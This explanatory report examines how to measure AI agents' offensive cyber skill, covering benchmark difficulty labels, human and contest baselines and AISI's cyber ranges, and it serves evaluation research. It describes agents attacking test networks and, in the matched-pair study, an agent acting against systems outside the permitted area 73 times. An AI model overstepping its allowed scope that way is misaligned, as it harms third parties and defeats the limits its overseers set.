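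When no model has solved a task, its fitted difficulty has a lower limit but no upper one, so readers can't tell from the table whether the task is slightly beyond today's models or impossible. If the models' training data included a published solution, they will pass and the program will rate the task as easy, even though an attacker without the solution might find it very hard.

The estimates also depend on which models are in the table. If all of them lack the same skill, tasks that require it will look hard until a model arrives that has it. That model may then appear to have improved enormously in general skill when it has only learned to do one particular thing.

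### How well do labels work on real systems?

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is a useful test of expert labels because its targets are real software and devices, including databases, browsers and phones. It was released in late June 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Every attempt at a challenge starts from the same position and has the same goal, such as reading a protected file, but nobody has planted a flaw or knows the solution in advance.

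Assessors can't examine a solution that nobody has found, so they have to predict a target's difficulty from its features. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* lists the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already had, how often people have found flaws in it, the attacker's starting privileges, the probable number of steps and the strength of the protections. It sorts the challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty. Irregular then ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the benchmark. The last column of the table converts the improvement into Rasch scale units.

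| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in Rasch units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

If the labels had worked as intended, each model's success rate would have fallen from one band to the next, but GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed across the first three. Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges and 14% of the Easy ones. If the Easy challenges had been two Rasch units easier than the Hard ones, it should have solved about 60% of them. Astra's success rate was highest on the Easy challenges, but it was higher on Hard than on Medium.

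Chance could explain Astra's nine-point gap between Medium and Hard. With 80 challenges in each band, two equally difficult bands would differ by that much about one time in four. Chance is a much less convincing explanation for why Sol's results show no real decline. Astra's uneven improvement also casts doubt on the labels, because if the challenges all tested a single skill, its gain should have been about the same in each band. Many challenges in the Easy band may depend on an ability that Astra has and Sol lacks.

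Another possible reason is that some targets have no usable flaw. The designers of a capture-the-flag task guarantee a solution, but a small, little-studied program can look easy to attack and still be secure. An Easy band with many such programs would produce low scores for every model. A Hard target might also contain a careless, unnoticed mistake. This may be why GPT-5.5's results matched the order of AISI's labels so much better, since those labels describe tasks with known solutions.

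Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is therefore weak evidence that it can beat especially difficult targets. The comparison between the models is much more reliable. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, and errors in the labels can't explain the difference because both models faced the same targets. Irregular advises reading results across the whole collection of challenges because any single difficulty estimate may be wrong, and it revises its estimates after seeing which attacks worked.

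Only the Elite label clearly separated its challenges from the others, and that band is small. Sol solved 34 challenges, and its rounded success rate was no higher than 17% in any band. If these rates are shares of challenges solved, the three lower bands must contain at least 194 of the 226 challenges, which leaves no more than 32 for Elite. Even with 32 Elite challenges, solving none would rule out only success rates above about 9%. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But the AI Security Institute reported that the same model solved the hardened Zero Energy network in every completed run. Either the two organisations used different standards for "hardened", or their targets require different skills.

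Difficulty also changes over time. Once somebody publishes a flaw, a challenge that used to require original research may need only a known technique, and a patch can close the route altogether. Irregular holds that a run in June can't be compared with one in September, even on the same version of the benchmark, because the challenges may have become easier in between. An analyst judging an incident likewise has to assess the target as it was on the day of the attack.

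### Targets without a label

A company's network has no difficulty label, so investigators often start with severity scores. The most widely used scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much damage this would do. In version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can exploit it over the internet, without a password or help from a user, and take full control of the affected software.

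A high CVSS score can thus mean that the attack is easy. If a working exploit was already public, an agent that exploited a critical vulnerability may only have had to download and run it, which doesn't show great skill. CVSS also leaves out the effort of discovering a flaw, which is the hardest part of many zero-day attacks.

A severity score rates a single flaw, not the whole network an attacker faces. Irregular won't assign a difficulty to a vulnerability on its own, and it uses Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, to explain why. An assessor would also have to know which application was running OpenSSL, what information the attacker had, and whether the attacker wanted to read some data or take over the machine.

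A network is roughly as difficult to attack as its easiest route, because an attacker needs only one way in. Adding up the scores of all its flaws therefore doesn't measure its difficulty. A route is at least as difficult as its hardest step. Suppose a network has two routes. One requires a zero-day in a well-tested firewall (b = 5). The other uses a leaked password (b = −3) and then a known flaw (b = −1). The network's difficulty is about −1, and fixing a hundred flaws elsewhere wouldn't change that. Cancelling the password would raise it to 5. Attackers also have to find the easiest route, so this calculation may somewhat underestimate the difficulty of a badly documented network.

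Patch age, the time since the software's maker released a fix that the owner hasn't installed, is more useful for judging an attack. If the agent exploited a flaw that had been public for two years, it probably didn't have to discover anything. If no patch existed, somebody had to find the flaw, though the agent may have learned of it from someone else. But patch age applies only to software flaws, and a fully updated network can still have a guessable password.

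Exposure means what an attacker can reach from the starting position. Services open to the internet are easy to count, but one forgotten test server may matter more than fifty well-maintained websites. In FrontierCyber, Irregular found that enabling one service or placing the agent on the same network as its target could create a new route. An owner who counts only internet-facing machines will overestimate the network's difficulty for an agent that begins inside.

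Security audits check whether an organisation has particular protections. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* recommends regular updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. It also points to Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme for protecting against common online threats. If an organisation recently failed an audit of these basics, that is good evidence of a weak target, but a pass is less informative because the scheme focuses on common attacks and the network may have changed since the assessment.

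Penetration tests, in which an organisation pays people to attack it, come closest to measuring difficulty. The result still depends on the testers' skill, the time they had and which systems were off limits. Most tests last one to two weeks, according to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Participants in that study had up to ten hours of active work, and the IT staff, who knew about the test, approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. A break-in that relied on those approvals would make the network look easier to attack than it was for an ordinary intruder.

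A failed penetration test sets only a loose lower limit on difficulty. At the 95% level, one failed attempt by a team with skill θ shows that the difficulty b is probably above θ − 2.9. Several failures by strong teams would raise that limit, if the teams worked independently and the network stayed the same. After a successful test, the owner should repair whatever the testers used, and once that is done the report no longer describes the current network. If the owner never made the repairs and an agent later gets in by the same route, the report shows that human testers could already do it.

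Unlike people who predict difficulty beforehand, investigators who reconstruct a break-in know which flaws the agent used. They can score the steps that exploited those flaws with a system such as SOLVE, even if the flaws were zero-days at the time. The score applies to the route the agent took, and the network may have had an easier one that the agent missed. Investigators also have to allow for hindsight, since a flaw usually looks more obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

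## Could other attackers have broken into the same target?

An evaluator who can't measure a target's difficulty directly can get a baseline by having a person, an older model or a simple tool attack the same unchanged target. The agent's break-in is weak evidence of capability if a novice also gets in, and strong evidence if skilled professionals make a serious attempt and fail.

The earlier worked example shows how much a baseline can add. The analyst gave an unfamiliar agent a 20% chance of being strong (θ = 3) rather than modest (θ = 0). After learning that the agent had broken into a target that was equally likely to be weak or hard, the analyst raised this to 27%. The table gives the analyst's new estimate of the chance that the agent is strong after one more attacker tries the same target.

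| Second attacker | If the second attacker gets in | If the second attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (θ = 0) | 21% | 59% |
| Professional (θ = 3) | 24% | 71% |

The second attacker's result changes the analyst's estimate of how hard the target is. A novice's failure alone would raise the chance that the target is hard from 50% to 95%, and a professional's failure alone would raise it to 99.5%. The calculation assumes that the second attacker really tried and had the same starting access, tools and time as the agent, conditions that few real comparisons meet.

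### Agents against professional penetration testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a Stanford-led experiment on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten paid professionals and several AI agents attacked it, each starting with a student's access rights. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that divides the work among sub-agents. Of its two versions, A1 used only GPT-5 and A2 used a mix of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

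Each valid finding earned points for its technical complexity and its severity. A2 came second with 95.2 points, behind a human with 111.4, and A1 came seventh with 53.2. A2's high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since A2 would still have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone.

However, all ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them system or administrator access. The public would have learned very little about the agent from hearing only that it had broken into the university, because every professional who tried could do the same. The evidence of A2's skill is its total score for complexity and severity, which was higher than the scores of nine of the ten professionals.

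The other agents did much worse, partly because of the software around the model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a simpler agent called CyAgent. Two other agents refused the task and another stalled early, so all three scored zero. A comparison with humans therefore tests a particular combination of model and software, and a poor result may be due to only one of them.

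A human baseline can be misleading even when every professional fails, as one server in the experiment shows. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old management server that all ten humans failed to exploit. Six of the humans had exploited the same flaw on a newer server, but their browsers couldn't open the old one's outdated web page. ARTEMIS worked from the command line and didn't need a browser. The humans did better on a machine with a graphical interface, where eight of the ten found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed until the researchers gave it hints.

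A live network also changes as people use and repair it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, avoided this problem by giving every attacker an identical copy of a simulated network. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use an AI agent. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code software running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours, and the agent also made one attempt on its own.

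| Attacker | Got into the outer zone | Reached the internal network | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people without AI | 20 | 3 | 26.75 |
| 20 people with AI | 20 | 13 | 65.95 |
| The agent alone (one run) | Yes | No | 76 |

Breaking into the outer zone, the part that faces the internet, is almost no evidence of skill here because everybody managed it. Reaching the internal network would have been impressive for an agent, since 17 of the 20 unaided people couldn't do it in the time they had. The agent found 22 separate problems in the outer zone, which raised its total score above the average of both human groups, but it didn't get as far as the best three unaided people. A single failed run rules out only success rates above 95%, so the agent might well have reached the internal network on another attempt.

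### Agents against teams in hacking contests

Contests attract far more human attackers than a laboratory can pay. In October 2025, the security firm Dragos ran a 48-hour competition on industrial control systems, and more than 1,000 teams entered. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Alias Robotics, describes how the company's agent, CAI, performed in it. CAI led between hours 7 and 8 and solved 32 of the 34 challenges. Its operators paused it at hour 24, and it finished sixth.

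The pause probably had little effect on CAI's result. CAI had made its last successful submission at about hour 20 and had already tried and failed to solve the two remaining challenges. Only the top three teams solved one of these, and no team solved the other. CAI solved 32 challenges, as did the teams in fourth and fifth place.

CAI reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team, which took 5.59 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI collected points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams on the way to 10,000, but one slow team lowers that average considerably. People helped CAI by fetching the challenges, submitting the answers and giving it occasional hints. CAI also read every official hint, and the published scores leave out the penalties for doing so.

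The contest is also only indirect evidence of how well an agent can break into systems. Fifteen of the challenges CAI solved involved forensics, recorded network traffic or event logs, and four were trivia questions. An agent could do well on these without being able to attack a live network.

Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and sells training, made a larger comparison the following month. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. On average across the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams'. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

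The larger ratio is a poor guide to how AI compares with experts because it measures AI against the typical entrant, and more than half of the human teams solved nothing. The comparison with the top teams is more relevant to judging whether a target needs expert skill.

Even the number of competitors can be unclear. At a Hack The Box contest in March 2025, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and placed 30th of 161 teams, according to Anthropic. CAI also solved 19 in what appears to be the same contest, but its makers reported 403 teams. Thirtieth place is in the top 19% of 161 teams but the top 8% of 403. The counts may differ because one leaves out inactive teams.

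A rank is also of little use if the challenges are too easy or too hard for the competitors. Claude solved 19 challenges but placed only 30th, so many teams must have solved nearly everything, and speed probably decided much of the order. Three weeks later, at the harder PlaidCTF contest, Claude solved nothing.

Human baselines without AI help are becoming hard to find. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for business security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, according to the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 159 had used AI tools for the work in the previous year. Unless evaluators ban these tools and check that people comply, they may be comparing an agent with a human who is using a similar agent.

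A baseline of unaided people shows whether a target was difficult before attackers had AI, while a baseline of people with AI shows whether an agent's ability to work alone adds anything. In the experiment with matched pairs, AI raised the share of people who reached the internal network from 15% to 65%, a gain of about 2.4 units on the Rasch scale. The same network therefore looks hard if judged by the results of unaided people, but fairly easy if judged by those of people with AI.

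### How equal are the conditions?

Equal time limits don't guarantee equal effort. The Stanford-led researchers ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten, to match the humans' limit. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in under two hours. The ten-hour limit may also have kept the humans from showing skills that only produce results after days of work.

Pay may affect effort too. The professionals at the university received a flat $2,000, and Yu and colleagues paid participants 1,000 yuan for completing the study, so neither group earned more by finding more flaws. A criminal gang that expects a large ransom might work on the same network for months. Professionals' failure in a short, fixed-price test shows that the target can withstand that much effort, but a patient attacker could still get in without AI.

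Prior knowledge of the target can help either a human or an agent. The professional who came first at the university had done a lot of outside reconnaissance before receiving the test machine, which may explain part of the lead over A2. An agent can have a similar advantage if its training data included a solution. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a campus contest whose organisers wrote 17 new challenges to prevent this. The best of 12 agent set-ups scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It had up to three attempts at each challenge, each with a spending limit.

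Humans can be more likely than agents to follow the rules of a test. In the matched-pair experiment, 2 of the 20 unaided people acted against systems outside the permitted area, compared with 15 of the 20 who used AI. The agent working alone did so 73 times. Real intruders have no permitted area, so a baseline from law-abiding professionals may overstate how hard the target is for criminals.

### Older models, scanners and past intrusions

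Hiring professionals after every incident would be slow and expensive, and the owner may not want more people attacking the network. Investigators have three cheaper options.

If an older model with the same tools, starting access and compute budget also gets in, the break-in is not evidence of a new capability. If the older model fails repeatedly, improved capability is a good explanation for the newer model's success. For example, the Astra models' successes on Zero Energy are more informative because GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts failed.

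In the campus contest, the best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 3 with the older, smaller Haiku 3.5. If the challenges were all equally hard, the gap would be about 2.4 Rasch units. The comparison is useful because the surrounding software stayed the same. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older system that ran Kimi K2.5 with human help to a newer one that runs Claude Opus 4.8 without it. It treats the difference as a change in capability without attributing it to a cause, because both the model and the system changed.

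An older model can be a poor baseline because it may refuse the task or struggle with software designed for its successor. Investigators also have to make sure that neither model can look up the incident online. An older model does have the advantage that its training usually ended before anyone published an account of the break-in.

A result from one older model may also be unrepresentative, so it helps to test many models on many targets. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports on an experiment with 19 models and 300 servers, in which the best success rate was 69.3%. If an investigator had results like these for each server, they could tell whether most models could manage a particular break-in.

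A vulnerability scanner checks systems for known flaws, and an exploit kit contains ready-made attacks on them. If an exploit kit can break into the target with its standard settings, the target was weak and the AI agent needed little skill. A scanner's report is less conclusive because it may list a flaw that nobody can exploit in practice.

A clean scan doesn't show that a target is hard to break into. The university in the ARTEMIS experiment scanned its systems every month and set deadlines for repairs, yet the ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities. Scanners can miss a password that someone has published elsewhere, and they may miss an attack that combines several minor problems. The professionals used scanners too, but the weaker professionals tended to rely on the output without checking it.

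None of the head-to-head experiments described above tested a scanner or exploit kit as a separate competitor, although doing so would have taken little effort. Researchers more often try to keep scanners from affecting the result. *Big Enough to Break Out*, for instance, bars its agents from using scanners that do most of an assessment on their own. That rule makes an agent's score a better measure of its own skill, but it doesn't show how many of the same targets a scanner would have exposed.

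If earlier intruders used the same route into the target and the owner never closed it, ordinary attackers were evidently able to break in. Flaws that were reported but not fixed are nearly as informative. In June 2025, Alias Robotics told a heat pump manufacturer about problems such as exposed services and default passwords, and the problems were still there more than 120 days later.

A history without intrusions is much harder to interpret. If 100 attackers made serious attempts and all failed, their success rate would probably be below 3%, which would put the target at least about 3.5 Rasch units above their skill. But owners seldom know how many serious attempts they have faced, and they may not have noticed the successful ones. A small company may have no known intrusions because nobody wanted to attack it.

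### Is matching humans the right test?

An agent can be dangerous without being as skilled as a professional, because it is cheap to run and many copies can run at once. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* criticises earlier comparisons from live contests for missing the gains in speed and efficiency that come from running many capable agents.

A less skilled attacker can break into systems for the same money if its time costs less. The experiment used rates of $60 an hour for a professional and about $18 for A1. Suppose each spends ten hours on every target and the professional gets into half of them. Each successful break-in by the professional then costs $1,200. A1 would match that cost with a success rate of only 15%, so it could be about 1.7 Rasch units less skilled than the professional.

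Attacks on easy targets can cost far less. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an agent that succeeded against 60% of a set of practice targets at $0.30 to $0.60 per run, or $0.50 to $1 per success. Even a highly skilled person would have to work extremely fast to match that cost.

The objection is right that low prices add to the danger, but that is no reason to include price in the measure of skill. Low prices help attackers most when they have many possible targets and don't care which ones they break into. They help much less against one particular hardened network, because when one attempt on a target fails, further attempts tend to fail too. A single score that combined skill with price could rank a cheap agent that only guesses passwords above an expensive one that discovers zero-days.

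Evaluators can avoid this by reporting success and cost separately. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did so for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems found and repaired software flaws. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities, and the cost was about $152 per successful task. The testing method in *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde and Mendes, 2026) likewise measures efficiency as well as the number of confirmed vulnerabilities.

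The two measures are partly linked, since an agent may solve more tasks with a larger budget. A report should therefore give the success rate at several budgets and the number of attempts that can run at once. The owner of a hardened network can then check the success rate at the highest budget, while an agency responsible for thousands of poorly protected small firms can work out how cheaply an attacker could get into many of them.

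Cost and performance figures also have to refer to the same version of the agent. In the ARTEMIS results, A2 came second and cost $59 an hour, almost exactly as much as a professional. A1 cost $18 an hour but came seventh. It is easy to combine A2's rank with A1's price and wrongly conclude that an $18-an-hour agent outperformed nine of ten professionals.

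## What changes when a test network is hardened?

After a real break-in, investigators have to judge an agent by whatever network it attacked. Evaluators who build a cyber range can choose the defences and give every model an identical copy. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on weakly defended ranges for most of 2026 and then on a hardened one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had outperformed its closest rival on a weakly defended range, never solved the hardened one.

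### How designers set the difficulty

AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges and later began building its own ranges. Ghanem describes the aim as a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. SpecterOps, an American security company, does much of the construction. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and the ability to run many copies at once. Separate copies are useful because an attack changes the network, and a second agent shouldn't benefit from what the first one broke.

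The designers' most important choice is whether to plant an attack path. If they do, they can divide the attack into steps and give credit for partial progress. But planted flaws tend to resemble well-known ones, so an agent can get far by recognising them. Without a planted path, the agent has to explore, but if every model fails, the designers can't tell whether the models lack the skill or the network has no way in. Once one model succeeds, the network is known to have a way in, so the other models' failures are some evidence that they lack the skill.

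A longer path is harder to complete even if no single step is harder. If the steps were independent, an agent with a 99% chance of passing each one would complete a 32-step chain 72% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 19%. These figures are only a guide, because real agents can go back and retry. But a long chain also tests whether an agent can keep track of what it has found over many hours.

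DeepSeek V4-Pro's results show that completing a long attack is partly a separate ability from solving short tasks. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the Chinese model, whose weights are downloadable, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's 32-step cyber range.

Other choices decide which skills the agent needs:

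- **Patching.** On a network with old software, a published exploit may be enough. On an updated one, the agent needs a misconfiguration, a stolen credential or a flaw that nobody has fixed.
- **Monitoring.** Defensive software may block an attack automatically, and people may respond to its alerts. If alerts have no consequences, the agent can use noisy methods that would get a real intruder caught.
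- **Starting access.** An agent may begin outside the network, inside it without a password, or with an ordinary employee's account. Each of these lets it skip more of the attack.
- **Internet access.** A connected agent can download tools and look up known flaws. It may also find a published solution or, as in Google's tests, end up attacking a real company.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is easy on most of these counts. It has a planted attack path and weak defences, and the attacker starts with access to the network. The range has about 20 machines in four segments, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

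The goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out what a compiled program does. The agent works from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. When its record of the attack grows too long for the model to read, the software condenses the earlier parts so the agent can continue.

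Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, but the difference hardly matters with so few runs. Yellow also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. That improvement could be luck, since two models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts each. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a later round of tests.

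After the first success, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also expected undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, which was a second reason to build harder ones.

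### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It has only seven steps, yet no model had completed it when AISI tested GPT-5.5. That result alone does not establish that AI agents are bad at industrial attacks.

Failing an industrial test range doesn't show that an agent can't attack industrial equipment. An attacker usually has to get through ordinary office-style computers first, and an agent that gets stuck there fails the range without ever attempting the industrial part. Its overall result is the same as that of an agent that reaches the equipment and doesn't know what to do with it. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to look at where each run stopped or start some runs next to the equipment.

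Yellow reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The limit suggested by the earlier failures had lasted only weeks.

The same model's results on the two ranges also show that the number of steps alone is a poor guide to difficulty. If the steps were independent and equally hard within each range, 6 successes in 10 on The Last Ones would mean a success rate of about 98% per step, and 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower would mean about 84%. The average Cooling Tower step would then be about 2.5 Rasch units harder. Part of that gap may come from how designers count steps, since they can describe the same work as one step or as five.

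### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security architecture. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers worked out how an attacker might proceed and chose defences accordingly.

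*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of those defences. The network has three parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Each has its own Active Directory forest, a Microsoft system that controls who may log in and what they may do. Taking over one forest doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the next. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on individual computers monitors for malicious activity.

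| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack path | Planted, 32 steps | None planted |
| Defences | Weak | Separate forests, protected internal traffic, automated endpoint protection |
| People responding to the attack | None | None |
| Starting access | Already on the network | Network access without login credentials, plus unintended access to internal systems |
| Goal | Copy data from a protected database | Gain administrative control of the research systems |

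To prove it had control, an agent had to recover the scrambled form of the research domain's main administrator password. AISI gave the agents this objective but no guidance on how to achieve it. The agents had no internet access, and nobody had used the range before, so they couldn't have looked up or memorised a solution.

### The results

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
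|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate only to 92%.

Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run is a better guide to what an attacker should expect, and it took roughly three times as long and cost roughly three times as much. Thesis9 also corrects a popular comparison between five months of human work and five hours of AI work. The five months went into building the network, and nobody has reported how long human experts would need to break into it.

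GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, though its rate on other hardened networks is much less certain. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so only time and cost distinguish them. The newer model took a little over a third as long as the older one.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz. AISI has allowed up to 100 million on The Last Ones, so an unusually large compute budget doesn't explain the typical success.

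Sol's failures are some of the best evidence that Zero Energy was harder. Astra's successes prove that the network could be breached, so Sol's task was not impossible. But AISI notes that Sol, the older model, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### How much harder was it?

AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but that it can't quantify the difference. One reason is that every model either always succeeded or always failed on Zero Energy. To place the two ranges on one scale, evaluators need at least one model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on both. In Rasch terms, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its ability at least 1.3 units above Zero Energy's difficulty, and Sol's failures put its ability somewhere below, but the results set no upper limit for Astra or lower limit for Sol. A model of intermediate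 skill would be much more useful for measuring the range's difficulty than another strong one.

Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, but it also has no planted path, a different layout and a different goal, so we can't tell which of these changes made Sol fail. The separate forests may have stopped it, or it may depend on finding flaws of a familiar kind. A cleaner experiment would use one network and switch a single protection on or off between runs. If Sol's success rate then fell from 60% to 10%, that protection would have added about 2.6 Rasch units of difficulty for Sol. Such figures would help network owners decide which protections to buy.

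The NCSC was less reserved than AISI about the size of the advance, and titled its 2026 publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Only weeks earlier, the agency had said that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about attacks that criminals had carried out, while the later one is about what the best models can do in a test.

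### What AISI means by original security research

AISI reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which it had never seen before in its ranges. The models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, tested them with experiments and combined what they learned from different systems, whereas an attacker who relies on known techniques tries one tool after another. When the models had no suitable tool, they built one or repaired a broken one. Zorz adds that the work drew on cryptography, the internal workings of operating systems and the analysis of network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages.

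"Original" describes how the models worked. It doesn't necessarily mean that they discovered zero-days, because a model can work out a weakness that specialists already know about. This matters less for judging capability than it may seem, because a model that can work out an attack without having seen it can probably do the same on other networks, while one that reproduces a published attack may fail when the details change.

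Second, AISI had little chance of seeing such behaviour earlier, because known techniques are enough on a range with planted flaws and weak defences. Even a model capable of research would not need it there, so its absence from the earlier tests is weak evidence about the earlier models. Sol's results on Zero Energy are stronger evidence, because known techniques were apparently not enough on that network and Sol never got through.

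### Was the network fully hardened?

Zero Energy fell short of a well-kept real network in a few ways. AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that isolates sensitive parts of the system, because it worked badly inside a simulated machine. This also disabled Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory. Attackers commonly spread through Windows networks by stealing such secrets, so the models faced one fewer standard obstacle.

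The machines also lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the newest updates on the machines were at least ten weeks old. Many real companies take longer than that to install updates, but a company that installs them promptly would have closed some flaws that were still open in the range.

These gaps may help explain the apparent conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't extend to "fully hardened targets". A network without Credential Guard or recent updates might not meet Irregular's standard. The two organisations also tested different kinds of target. Irregular's hardest challenges are individual products that experts have examined for years, while a company network has many combinations of machines and settings where an attacker could find a mistake.

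Other differences from real networks could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It is small, so an attacker has fewer machines to search but also fewer ways in. Real employees who can be tricked and forgotten old systems often help intruders, and Zero Energy has neither. A real company with the same formal protections could well be easier to attack.

The range also has no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on them to manage logins. Success on Zero Energy is therefore little direct evidence about attacks on cloud systems. Separate work by the AI Security Institute gives some reason to expect the skills to carry over. A frontier model found a misconfiguration in a shared cloud system that let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it, and the search cost less than £150.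 But this was one flaw in one system, and finding a route is only part of an attack.

### How much does the setup error matter?

AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before attacking the internal systems. A misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services from the start. They still had no login credentials, but they were in roughly the position of an intruder who had already gained a foothold.

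The misconfiguration removes most of the evidence about how well an agent can break in from outside. Suppose one agent could get past the outward-facing machines 90% of the time and another only 10% of the time. If both could reliably complete the remaining steps, both would have scored 12 out of 12 on the misconfigured range. On the range as AISI designed it, they would have scored about 11 and 1.

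The evidence about what happened after that point is much more reliable. The models still had to get from a position with no password to full control of the research systems, across a network whose designers had tried to prevent that. The comparison with The Last Ones also still holds, since that range begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. The error doesn't easily explain why Astra beat Sol, because either Sol failed despite having the same head start, or it never noticed the extra access and noticing it was part of what made Astra better.

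The mistake also shows that a network with no planted path can still be easy to attack, because an accidental weakness can be trivial to exploit, while a planted one is at least as hard as its designers chose to make it. Expert designers and a government review didn't prevent this mistake, and real companies, whose networks get less scrutiny, make similar ones. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two stages separately by starting some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

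### Safeguards, detection and the limits of a narrow goal

AISI tested the models with safeguards disabled, so the results don't show that any subscriber could attack a company this way. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra checks on anyone who wanted broader access. The company reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal rates for individual requests don't show how often a determined user could complete a 15-hour attack, which would take a great many requests, with monitoring throughout.

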